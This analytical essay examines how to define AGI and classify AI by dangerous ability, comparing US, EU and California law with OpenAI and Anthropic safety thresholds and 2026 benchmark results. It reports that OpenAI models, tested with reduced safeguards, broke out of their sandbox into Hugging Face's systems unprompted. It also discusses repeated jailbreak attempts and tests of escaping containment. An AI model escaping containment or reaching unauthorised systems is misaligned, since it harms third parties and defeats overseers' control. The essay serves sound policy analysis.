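The risk that people will misuse a model depends on what it can do, what its safeguards let through, who has access and what those people intend. A company can change who has access, and often the safeguards too, without changing what the model can do.

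In June 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products. The public got Claude Fable 5, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model "with the safeguards lifted in some areas". On some guarded topics, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers Fable 5's users instead, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write a program exploiting an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

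The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how much the access policy can matter. In this example, attackers make up a larger share of users for the version without safeguards, even after vetting, because they have more reason to seek it out.

| | Open release with safeguards | Vetted release without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 1,000 |
| Share who want to attack someone | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
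| Would-be attackers | 100 | 0.1 on average |
| Share of them who get past the safeguards | 5% | 100% |
| Attackers with full use of the model | 5 | 0.1 on average |

The model has the same ability in both columns, but the version without safeguards helps one-fiftieth as many attackers. If the company removed the safeguards from the open release, the number of attackers it helps would rise from 5 to 100.

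Outsiders can rarely check such numbers for a real model. The testers with full access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities include the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to name the organizations. The share of attackers who get past the safeguards is also hard to estimate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That doesn't mean 91.5% of attackers would fail, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a person who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. The true figure could be much lower, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI adds monitoring and stricter rules for suspicious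 accounts.

A dangerous ability can cause harm without a malicious user. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards when the models broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore plans for severe cyber harm from both malicious people and unauthorized action by the model itself. "Misuse" covers only the first, so "dangerous capability" is the better name for what the two have in common. Evaluators can test for such a capability before either kind of harm happens.

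### The case for classifying AI by dangerous ability

Governments can act on a specific danger much more easily than on a general level of intelligence. A health minister who learns that a new model can help an amateur make a known pathogen can ask who has access to the model, what it refuses to explain and how well the developer protects it against theft. It's unclear what she should do if she learns only that the model has an AGI Score of 80%.

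Dangerous abilities may also arrive long before general ones. Rowan, a hypothetical program with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), learned only from genetic sequences. It designs dangerous new viruses, although only a trained virologist can use the designs. It can't do general tasks such as reading a newspaper, so rules tied to the AGI Score would miss it. Maple, another hypothetical program, has every cognitive ability of a well-educated adult but is bad at advanced biology and hacking, because its developers kept both out of its training.

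Models' uneven abilities strengthen this argument. The AGI Score counts weaknesses because a general mind shouldn't have large gaps. But an attacker can choose which of a model's abilities to use and rely on people or other software for the rest. A weakness in an unrelated ability, such as keeping a musical beat, therefore doesn't make a model that writes excellent malware any safer.

One could go further and argue that danger belongs in the definition of AGI. Many people hear about AGI mainly as something the world has to prepare for, so announcing that a harmless system had met the definition might alarm them needlessly. Under some definitions, though, a separate misuse condition would add little. If a Competent AGI has to match the median virologist at virology and the median security engineer at security, it will probably be dangerous in both fields. The condition would matter much more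 for the AGI Score, which leaves out specialized knowledge and would classify Maple as AGI.

### What three laws join together

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, created the category of "dual-use foundation model". It covered models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and could be used in a wide range of contexts. A model also had to show, or be easily modified to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", the economy or public health. The order's examples were making it much easier for non-experts to obtain biological and other weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

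The order applied to models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards". It would therefore have classified Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same way, regardless of their risk of misuse. This means the category is defined by dangerous ability, with size and generality as additional criteria.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a category for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". To be general-purpose, a model must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of tasks competently. A general-purpose model falls into the systemic-risk category if its capabilities "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The law presumes that a model meets this capability test if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model based on criteria that include its number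 of business users. A model could therefore enter the category because its sales rose, much as Hazel lost its cost advantage when wages fell.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in 2025, defines the model and the danger separately. A "frontier model" is a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations, whether or not it is dangerous. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several listed acts, such as "expert-level assistance" in making a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the control of the developer or user. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly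 revenue.

Suppose Maple has hundreds of billions of parameters and its training took 10²⁷ calculations, while Rowan's took 10²⁴.

| Category | Conditions it joins | Maple | Rowan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use foundation model (US, revoked) | Generality, size and dangerous ability | No, unless developers could easily add the ability | No, too small and narrow |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk (EU) | Generality and capabilities at the frontier, or comparable impact | Presumed yes | No, too narrow |
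| Frontier model (California) | Generality and computing used in training | Yes | No, too narrow and too little computing |

None of the three categories includes Rowan, although the danger from narrow systems like it is one of the main reasons to classify AI by danger. The executive order partly made up for this. Until officials set technical conditions, its reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or more than 10²³ if the data was mainly biological sequences. That temporary rule would have covered Maple and Rowan, even though neither met the definition.

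Covering Maple isn't necessarily a mistake. Regulators can estimate early on how much computing a model's training uses, but they may not know whether the model is dangerous until somebody has tested it thoroughly. A law can reasonably use computing to decide which developers must look for dangers, but its label is not a finding that a model is dangerous or is AGI.

### How companies set their thresholds

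AI companies have written thresholds for specific dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI adds an area only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route to harm, evaluators must be able to measure the ability, and the harm must be severe, impossible in that form with older tools, and either immediate or beyond remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

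This threshold is far higher than California's. An attack that killed 60 people could count as catastrophic under SB 53 but fall well below "severe" in OpenAI's framework. The company says it handles many lesser harms through other safety measures.

Each area has a "High" threshold for abilities that significantly increase existing dangers, and a "Critical" one for abilities that could create a new kind of danger. The framework lists the ability, the harm it could lead to and the required safeguards in separate columns. A model can therefore cross a threshold and still be released if OpenAI judges that the safeguards make the remaining risk small enough. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* similarly allowed a model that had passed a capability threshold to be deployed once the required safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment was complete.

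OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires that a model give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond the help novices could have got from the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year is sensible. Otherwise, each company could say that its model adds nothing because a rival's model already gives novices the same help.

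A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, once connected to laboratory equipment, complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention. Rowan might meet the first condition. It would then be Critical without being High, because its designs are useless to novices. Systems therefore don't necessarily reach the levels in order, even within the same area.

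Four of the seven kinds of AI named by Hendrycks and colleagues have a close counterpart in OpenAI's framework.

| Kind | Closest category at OpenAI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Critical, biological and chemical | Helping an expert can be enough for OpenAI |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Critical, cybersecurity | OpenAI specifies well-defended targets and little or no human guidance |
| Self-Sustaining AI | Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | OpenAI adds illegal activities that cause severe harm |
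| Recursive AI | Critical, AI self-improvement | OpenAI offers a test of pace as an alternative |

The test of pace is whether a model has caused a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. OpenAI calls this effect a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is a capability, namely a research agent that outperforms human scientists. A company short of computing power might have such an agent without reaching that pace.

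OpenAI used to group several of these abilities under "Model Autonomy". In 2025 it separated self-improvement, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication because their risks and tests differ. This is a practical argument against bundling them. Staff using a single autonomy level would have known that something had changed, but not whether to look for runaway research or for copies of the model on somebody else's servers.

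Thresholds of this kind change often. Anthropic's version history (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. In March 2025 the company split its AI research threshold into one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. In April 2026 it clarified that doubling the pace of AI progress referred to overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. A laboratory could double its researchers' productivity without doubling progress if it had no extra computing for their experiments. A month later, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to track the danger more closely.

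Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is also rewriting its framework, which it announced in August 2026 as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely date from 2023. Revising a safety threshold after learning more about a danger is good, but revising the meaning of AGI in this way would be less so, because a prediction of AGI made in 2024 would refer to something different by 2026.

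Policy choices also determine what counts as a danger. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion, with a Critical threshold for content that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. The 2025 version dropped the category, which didn't make any model less persuasive but changed how OpenAI handles the risk. Instead of tracking the ability, the company now polices its use through rules for its models' behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the company's reasons unconvincing and argued that the need for a response from society doesn't excuse the developer from doing its part.

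Dangerous abilities are not always easy to measure either. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Graders of the AGI Score have a similar problem. Narrower questions are often easier to test, but the main advantage of these thresholds is that developers know what to do once a model crosses one.

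### Misuse as a condition for AGI

If AGI had to be dangerous as well as generally intelligent, Maple would not be AGI, even though it could hold a conversation, learn a new job and plan a wedding as well as any graduate. The definition would also exclude nearly all people, as the thresholds for self-improvement do, because most people lack the dangerous skills it would require.

Rowan could not pass a definition that requires both generality and danger, because it isn't general. But it could pass if danger alone were enough to qualify, or if dangerous skills counted toward a total score. Suppose half the points came from general ability and half from skill at biology and hacking, and a program needed 50% to count as AGI. A program with perfect marks in biology and hacking could then pass with no points for general ability, even if it could not read.

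If misuse risk is part of the definition, a company can also stop a model from counting as AGI by making it refuse more often or by checking customers more carefully. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but it is also better at refusing to do so for the wrong person, so a definition based on what an attacker can get out of the model might rank Astra as less advanced. Fable 5 would rank below Mythos 5, although they are the same underlying model, and would move up whenever Anthropic made its safeguards less cautious.

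A defender of the misuse condition could reply that evaluators should test the model with its safeguards off. The executive order took that approach by disregarding technical safeguards, and OpenAI notes that its published Astra results reflect special access, not the default product. Testing this way solves the problem with refusals and access. But the condition then concerns dangerous ability rather than misuse, and it still excludes Maple.

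Some safeguards reduce a model's ability. Hendrycks and colleagues cite work on "unlearning", which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. If unlearning removes knowledge of virology, the model should score lower on a virology test. Its score on a test of general intelligence should hardly change, since few well-educated adults could answer the questions it would now miss.

The label also carries prestige, as the announcements of September 2026 showed. If a system had to be dangerous to count as AGI, a company that wanted to announce AGI would have a reason to keep dangerous skills in its model, or at least to advertise them. A company that wanted to avoid the label could remove one skill and leave the rest. A definition shouldn't encourage companies to make a general system more dangerous than it needs to be.

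### Whether the list of seven succeeds

Giving dangerous abilities their own names makes it possible to track them while keeping them out of the definition of AGI. A government can then set rules for virus design and apply them to Rowan immediately, and to a general system only if it can also design viruses. Hendrycks and colleagues take this middle position in their list of seven kinds of AI, and the basic idea is sound.

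The presentation is weaker, because a reader who sees only the numbered list could easily take it for a sequence. Letters or bullet points would have worked as well and been less likely to be read as a sequence.

The list also mixes different types of criteria, and the two names that refer to harms could mislead. If a model met the definition of Pandemic AI, a newspaper would have to call it that even if a vaccine laboratory had used it only to help prevent pandemics. "Pathogen-engineering AI" would be less vivid, but it would describe the ability without implying how people use it.

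An AI may also meet the definition of Pandemic AI too late for the label to serve as a warning. The definition requires an AI to "engineer and produce" new pathogens. Rowan only designs them, so on a strict reading it doesn't qualify. Neither does a model that explains each step to an amateur who wants to make a known pathogen, although OpenAI would classify that model as High. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a question-and-answer test of virology among their sources for this kind of AI. Good results on the test are a reason for concern, but they show knowledge, not an ability to produce anything.

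*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* shows how a more consistent list might work. It sorts definitions of AGI by a single criterion, the unit of achievement each one uses, such as task performance, economic substitution, a psychological profile or efficiency at acquiring skills. It classifies a definition that combines several units by its main one and flags it as a hybrid. The paper leaves out company safety levels because they exist to decide what a company may deploy.

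The seven kinds can be sorted in a similar way, by what an evaluator would have to find out.

| Type of criterion | Question | Kinds on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive level | How does the system compare with people across mental tasks? | AGI, Superintelligence |
| Dangerous ability | What severe harm could it cause or help with if its safeguards were off? | Pandemic AI, Cyberwarfare AI |
| Persistence | Could it keep itself running without its owner? | Self-Sustaining AI |
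| Research function | Could it develop better successors without people? | Recursive AI |
| Economic effect | Is it better and cheaper at almost all work, and is human labor obsolete? | Replacement AI |
| Exposure to misuse | Who can use which abilities, and behind which safeguards? | None |

The last row is empty because all seven kinds describe the AI or its economic effects, not the terms on which people can use it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would get the same answers in the rows about underlying ability but different answers in the last row. A regulator would use that row to record a change in Anthropic's customer checks, which would fit nowhere else on the list.

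Some kinds still overlap after sorting. Self-Sustaining AI has to be able to defend its existence, which could be a dangerous ability as well as a sign of persistence, and OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a danger in its own right. The rows separate the kinds by the evidence each one needs. It is up to companies and governments to decide which kinds should trigger safeguards, and they can change that decision without changing what AGI means.

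## The case for dropping the term

In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". According to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is not a super* (2025), he blamed the many definitions that different companies and people use. He added that even a definition based on doing much of the world's work has problems, because the nature of work keeps changing. (Thirteen months later, his company's president welcomed everyone to the AGI era.)

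Other critics think the term has problems that agreeing on a better definition wouldn't solve. Some object to the concept itself, some to its use as a research goal, and some to the idea that anything in particular would happen once a system reached AGI.

### A description that is also praise

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described what he called "essentially contested concepts", such as democracy and art. Calling a country democratic describes how it chooses its government, but also praises the country. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about its elections and still disagree about whether it is a democracy.

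*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies this idea to AGI. The word "intelligence" has several of the features Gallie listed: it praises what it describes, covers many separate things, can change in use as new cases appear, and is used by rival groups who know that others dispute their usage. The paper predicts that more evidence about what AI systems can do won't end the dispute by itself. Its example is the debate over the 2023 claim that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, in which both sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted.

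Musser writes that when programs beat people at chess and Go, the field redrew the boundary to keep machines and humans apart, but that the leading laboratories now try to erase it. Both moves are easier to understand if the label confers status.

The prediction seems right, but it doesn't show that the term can't be fixed. Values affect the choice of a definition much more than its application. Doctors decide where high blood pressure begins by weighing the harm of treating too many people against the harm of treating too few. Once they have chosen a number, they can measure whether a patient is above it. Similarly, people who disagree about whether AGI should require long-term memory can still agree on whether GPT-5 remembers yesterday's conversation.

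Gallie also required that rival users trace their concept back to a shared exemplar. Without one, they may just be using the same word for different things. The paper leaves open whether AGI meets this condition, and there is reason to doubt that it does. A human being is a good exemplar of the quick learner Chollet has in mind, but a poor one of an economy that no longer needs workers. If there is no shared exemplar, giving the different concepts separate names would end most of the dispute, which would be a reason to repair the terminology rather than give up on it.

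A contested concept can still be worth keeping. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, cite scholars who class privacy as essentially contested and consider the disagreement useful because it lets the concept adapt to new technology. They object to what happens when a whole field adopts a contested topic as its goal, not to contested topics in themselves.

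### A poor goal for research

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI worsens. Researchers assume they agree on a goal because they share a word for it. Vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute. People present choices about values as purely technical ones. Researchers pursue a goal because of money, fashion or luck, even though it has little scientific or social merit. Developers rely on a tool's generality to put off deciding what it is for. The communities and disciplines that AGI would affect have little say in the goal.

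They call the fifth trap "generality debt", after "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that cause more work later. They count eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, including the number of tasks a system can do, whether developers could train it for any task, and how well it handles data it hasn't seen. A company can promise a general assistant without choosing among these, but testers can't check a product under normal operating conditions if nobody has said what those are.

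The paper recommends that researchers set more specific goals, pursue many of them at once and let more people help choose them. In practice, this could mean dividing computing power among different lines of research instead of using most of it for AGI.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that a better definition of AGI would remove the need for a different goal. They point out that people often want AGI as a goal because it promises a single vision for the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also argue that no definition can remove the word's cultural significance, which lets interested parties attach hopes and fears to it to ask for more money or power. Still, they credit Morris and colleagues with bringing disagreements about goals and risks into the open, and admit that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps.

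The second point, that a precise definition of AGI could mislead the public, is more convincing. *The easiest way to achieve artificial general intelligence*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, illustrates this with the word "sentience". If a scientist redefined the word narrowly, a robot might meet the new definition by recognizing itself in a mirror, and people who read the headlines would think it was sentient in the sense they already had in mind.

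It is less clear how much of the damage is due to the pursuit of AGI. Researchers also chase benchmark scores and make vague claims in parts of the field unrelated to AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that pursuing AGI makes these habits worse, but they don't compare research that has AGI as its goal with research that doesn't. One of their historical examples is the long neglect of deep learning while industry invested in expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules), but that boom predated the term AGI. Goertzel's circle later adopted the term to revive work that most of the field had abandoned, so at first the term probably made research more varied.

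The paper suggests supporting and benefiting human beings as an overarching goal, if the field still wants one. That goal can be disputed at least as much as AGI. Researchers can measure whether a hearing aid helps the people who wear it, but adding up benefits across everyone would require weights as open to dispute as those in the AGI Score.

The argument is also about pursuing AGI as a goal rather than about using the word. A forecaster can use a definition of AGI without wanting anyone to build it.

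### A milestone without a break in effects

In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 AI Snake Oil essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether reaching AGI would matter much at the time. They contrast it with the atomic bomb. The explosion made it clear that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal, and the bomb soon affected the war. With AGI, they expect that no particular level of ability would stand out as the threshold, and that crossing one would have no immediate effect on the world.

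Their main reason is that a new technology affects the economy only as people adopt it. Companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganize, and governments have to adjust laws. This took decades for electricity and computing. Even during the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year, and the period was remarkable because growth continued for so long. They conclude that businesses and governments have no reason to do anything differently if a company declares that it has built AGI.

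They also think every kind of definition fails. A definition based on effects can't be applied until the technology has spread. In medical research, for example, an AI can't fully replace a researcher unless people allow it to run large experiments on patients. They say people shouldn't and won't allow that, however capable the AI is. A definition based on humanlike inner workings is very hard to test because those workings are difficult to observe. A definition based on test results encourages developers to build systems that do well on the tests without being useful.

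OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra support part of this argument, since they depended on the model's rating in computer security and not on whether anyone called it AGI. But they also show that a threshold can matter immediately if it concerns one specific ability.

Slow adoption also delays benefits more than harms. A hospital may need years to reorganize around a new system, while a thief who has a program for breaking into hospitals can use it as soon as he picks a target. Narayanan and Kapoor answer worries about catastrophe by distinguishing capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on what people let it do. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 makes this distinction harder to rely on, since nobody had given OpenAI's models access to that company's systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI had designed the test environment badly. That may be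 true, but an environment that contains a weak model may not contain a strong one, so capability still affects how much power a system can get.

They allow for one exception, which is that some effects might be sudden if AI could improve itself without limit, and they want early warning systems for this. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this ability, because a system could be AGI and still be far from having it, or be close to having it without being AGI. This is correct for the cognitive definitions, but not for a definition of AGI as Recursive AI.

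Even if AGI is not a milestone, the term could still be useful. Historians still need the phrase "industrial country", although no single day or event turned Britain into one.

### What people say instead

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recommends more specific terms in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*. She advises anyone who expects a dramatic change to name the milestone that would cause it and explain why. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses several older substitutes, including a "point of no return" after which people concerned about AI risk can no longer do much to reduce it.

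| Term | What it requires | Does it bundle? |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Outstanding intellectual work, and the means to act online and direct people | Yes, ability with access |
| Human-level AI (LeCun) | Parity with people | Yes, unless it specifies the people and tasks |
| Superintelligence | Being far smarter than people in most or all ways | Yes, many abilities |
| Fully automated AI research (Toner) | Doing all AI research without people | Little |
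| AI as adaptable as humans (Toner) | Adapting to new work as well as people do | Little |
| Self-sufficient AI (Toner, after Cotra) | Needing no people for energy, chips or anything else | Yes, on purpose |
| AI with moral status (Toner) | Consciousness or another reason to deserve moral concern | Little, but no accepted test exists |
| Point of no return | People's loss of the ability to reduce AI risk much | Yes, AI with human institutions |

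Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the term "powerful AI" instead of "AGI" to be more precise. Narayanan and Kapoor object that his description starts with abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing excellent novels, and then adds things people would have to permit, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. If they are right, disconnecting a system from the Internet could stop it from counting as powerful AI. Amodei could avoid this by requiring only that the system be able to use the Internet when given access.

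Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, prefers "human-level AI" because he considers human intelligence specialized, not general. His term avoids the dispute about generality, but people can still disagree about which humans and which tasks to use for comparison. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Those tasks require literary, physical and social skills, and a system could have any one of these without the others. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart describe the meaning of "human-level AI" as just as elusive and contested as that of "AGI".

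Toner accepts that "superintelligence" is vague too, but thinks the term still works because today's systems are so far from it. *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a LessWrong post that shares her title and most of her views, argues instead that superintelligence isn't far away in fields where a system's answers are easy to verify. If so, people will soon be arguing about whether superintelligence has arrived, for the same reasons they now argue about AGI.

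Toner's specific milestones work best because she separates each one from its predicted effect, such as an intelligence explosion. But each term covers less than "AGI" does. A teacher who wants to know whether AI can do her job learns little from hearing that it has automated AI research.

### A clear direction and a vague border

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, defends the vagueness of the term. He argues that a vague destination still gives a clear direction from far away, and that people start to dispute its exact location only as they approach. *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, another LessWrong post, illustrates the idea with a holiday in New York. Travelers who live far away can easily agree to buy plane tickets, but closer to the trip they have to decide whether they meant the state or the city, and then which theater and which seats.

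The post goes further and treats the disagreement as a sign that AGI is close. One commenter objected that people also disagree about what the Second Coming will look like, which does not show that it is near. The objection works if the disagreement is about what the term means. Two decades ago, when no system was near any of the usual standards for AGI, a survey had already collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence. Disagreement about whether an existing system qualifies is better evidence, because it suggests that the system meets some definitions and not others. Systems that meet the remaining definitions could still be decades away.

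Toner describes AGI similarly but draws a different conclusion. She compares it to a cloud, which is easy to point at from a distance but no help with directions once you are inside it. She thinks today's best systems are already inside. Irving's argument explains why the term was useful when all AI systems were narrow, but it gives much less reason to keep using the term to judge a system that already exists.

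Another reply is that useful terms often have vague borders. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive but still use the word "life". Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reason this way in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* to argue that current AI is generally intelligent. They write that any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*), but that people can recognize clear cases, such as humans.

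They use three levels of evidence instead of a single test. Johnson summarizes the levels in a University of California article. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires expert work, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. They conclude that the leading language models have reached the first two levels.

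This answer deals with disagreement about where to draw the line, but people also disagree about which systems are closer to AGI. Baldness doesn't have this second problem, because people who disagree about how much hair a man has to lose before he is bald still agree that losing more makes him balder. Elm, which knows a great deal but learns badly, is closer to AGI than Fir on the AGI Score and further from it on Chollet's definition. Moving the threshold on either scale wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

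The same problem comes up in replies to Chen and colleagues, who start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Daniel Story, a commenter on Daily Nous, notes that they later dismiss the demand for a body as biased toward humans, although their own definition relies on a comparison with humans. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that they slip from general intelligence to AGI. Both complaints are about a change of meaning and would apply wherever the border was drawn.

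A particular definition of AGI can therefore reasonably have vague borders. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, for example, could still be useful despite some doubt about how educated its "well-educated adult" has to be. But this doesn't justify using "AGI" without saying whose definition is meant.

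## Whether the proposed categories occur together in real systems

If the seven kinds of AI defined by Hendrycks and colleagues always arrived together, it would hardly matter which of them people called AGI, because a government could infer from a single announcement what to expect about ability, danger and jobs. Whether they arrive together depends partly on how the definitions overlap, since some nearly contain others, and partly on what real systems can do.

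### Which definitions imply others

| If a system is | must it also be | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AGI | Almost. "Virtually all domains" leaves room for one gap, and one gap keeps the AGI Score below 100% |
| Superintelligence | Recursive AI | Almost, if AI research is one of the domains and a markedly better successor is still possible |
| Superintelligence | Cyberwarfare AI | Almost, unless its developers removed its hacking skills |
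| Superintelligence | Pandemic AI | No, because producing a pathogen takes a laboratory as well as knowledge |
| Replacement AI | AGI | Almost, if one system does all the work |
| Replacement AI | Recursive AI | No, because AI research is a tiny share of all tasks and "almost all" can leave it out |
| Recursive AI | AGI | No, because AI research doesn't use every ability in the AGI Score |
| AGI | Any of the other six | No |

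The last answer matters most to whether the categories occur together. Maple, which has a well-educated adult's abilities but no dangerous skills, is AGI by that answer's definition and need not meet any other definition on the list.

Seven yes-or-no properties can combine in 2⁷ = 128 ways. If the four answers of "almost" were strict rules, a Superintelligence would also have to be AGI, Recursive AI and Cyberwarfare AI. Only the other three properties could vary, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. For systems that aren't Superintelligences, the only remaining rule is that Replacement AI must be AGI. That allows three of the four combinations of those two properties and all 16 combinations of the other four, which gives 3 × 16 = 48. So even under these strict rules, 56 of the 128 combinations are possible.

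The properties could still occur together for practical reasons. Developers improve their models with more computing power and better training, and the gains usually spread across many abilities, as Krakauer's correlations between benchmarks suggest. If every new model got better at everything at the same pace, models would cross the thresholds in a fixed order, and the list of seven would work as a scale even though no definition implied the next one.

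It would count against such a scale if a new model improved greatly in one area but not at all in another, or if two models had similar general ability but different dangerous abilities. The models of 2026 provide some evidence of both.

### How Astra learns unfamiliar games

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that both finishing and the number of actions a player needs matter in ARC-AGI-3's games. The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public. For each level, it is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level.

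Astra did better than this baseline on 96% of levels and used 52% fewer actions on average. The result is striking because the baseline excludes everyone who failed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong.

These efficiency figures come from the set-up that preserves Astra's reasoning between moves, in which it scored 99.9%. In the standard set-up, Astra can keep only the notes it chooses to write, and it scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% in the first set-up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points higher than the maximum-effort score in the standard set-up. Keeping earlier work seems to have mattered more than thinking harder about each move.

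On the standard set-up, Astra scored 62.7%, eight times the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many reports unfairly compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different set-up. TNW admits that its launch coverage did this too.

Neither set-up shows whether Astra would remember a game the next day. GPT-5 scored zero on that kind of memory in the AGI Score. If Astra also scored zero, a perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't raise that score. The action count also leaves out Astra's training, so it doesn't establish that Astra learns as efficiently as people do, in Chollet's sense.

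ARC Prize also notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted by ACS, says the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, but doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI.

The AGI Society compared Astra's results with a much longer list of proposed tests. It found evidence for several dimensions of general intelligence, but noted that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on others. For Turing's imitation game, it had to use results from earlier GPT models.

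It also warns against crediting Astra with another system's work. Within days of the AGI announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalize and verify it. If AGI has to be one system, a company can't claim to have built it by combining the best results of several.

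### One model with three ratings

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the same model Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement.

This is good evidence that the properties can occur separately, but part of the difference could come from where OpenAI set the thresholds. With a lower threshold for self-improvement, Astra might have been rated High for that too. Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tests avoids this problem.

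| Area | Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New games | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 7.8% | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | Irregular |
| Hacking | Breaking software similar to what OpenAI uses to contain its models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | OpenAI |
| Biology | Reproducing biological AI models from published papers | 69% | 83% | SecureBio |
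| Biology | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 66.5% | 65.9% | SecureBio |
| Biology | WCB, another biology benchmark | 67.6% | 61.6% | SecureBio |
| Biology | Predicting which variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble well (correlation) | 0.529 | 0.528 | OpenAI |

Irregular, a security company, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, are outside testers, but OpenAI published their results. Astra more than doubled Sol's scores on both hacking tests. In biology, one score rose, one fell and two barely changed. The small differences could be noise, but if a single trend were behind all of these results, such a large gain in hacking should have come with a clear improvement in biology.

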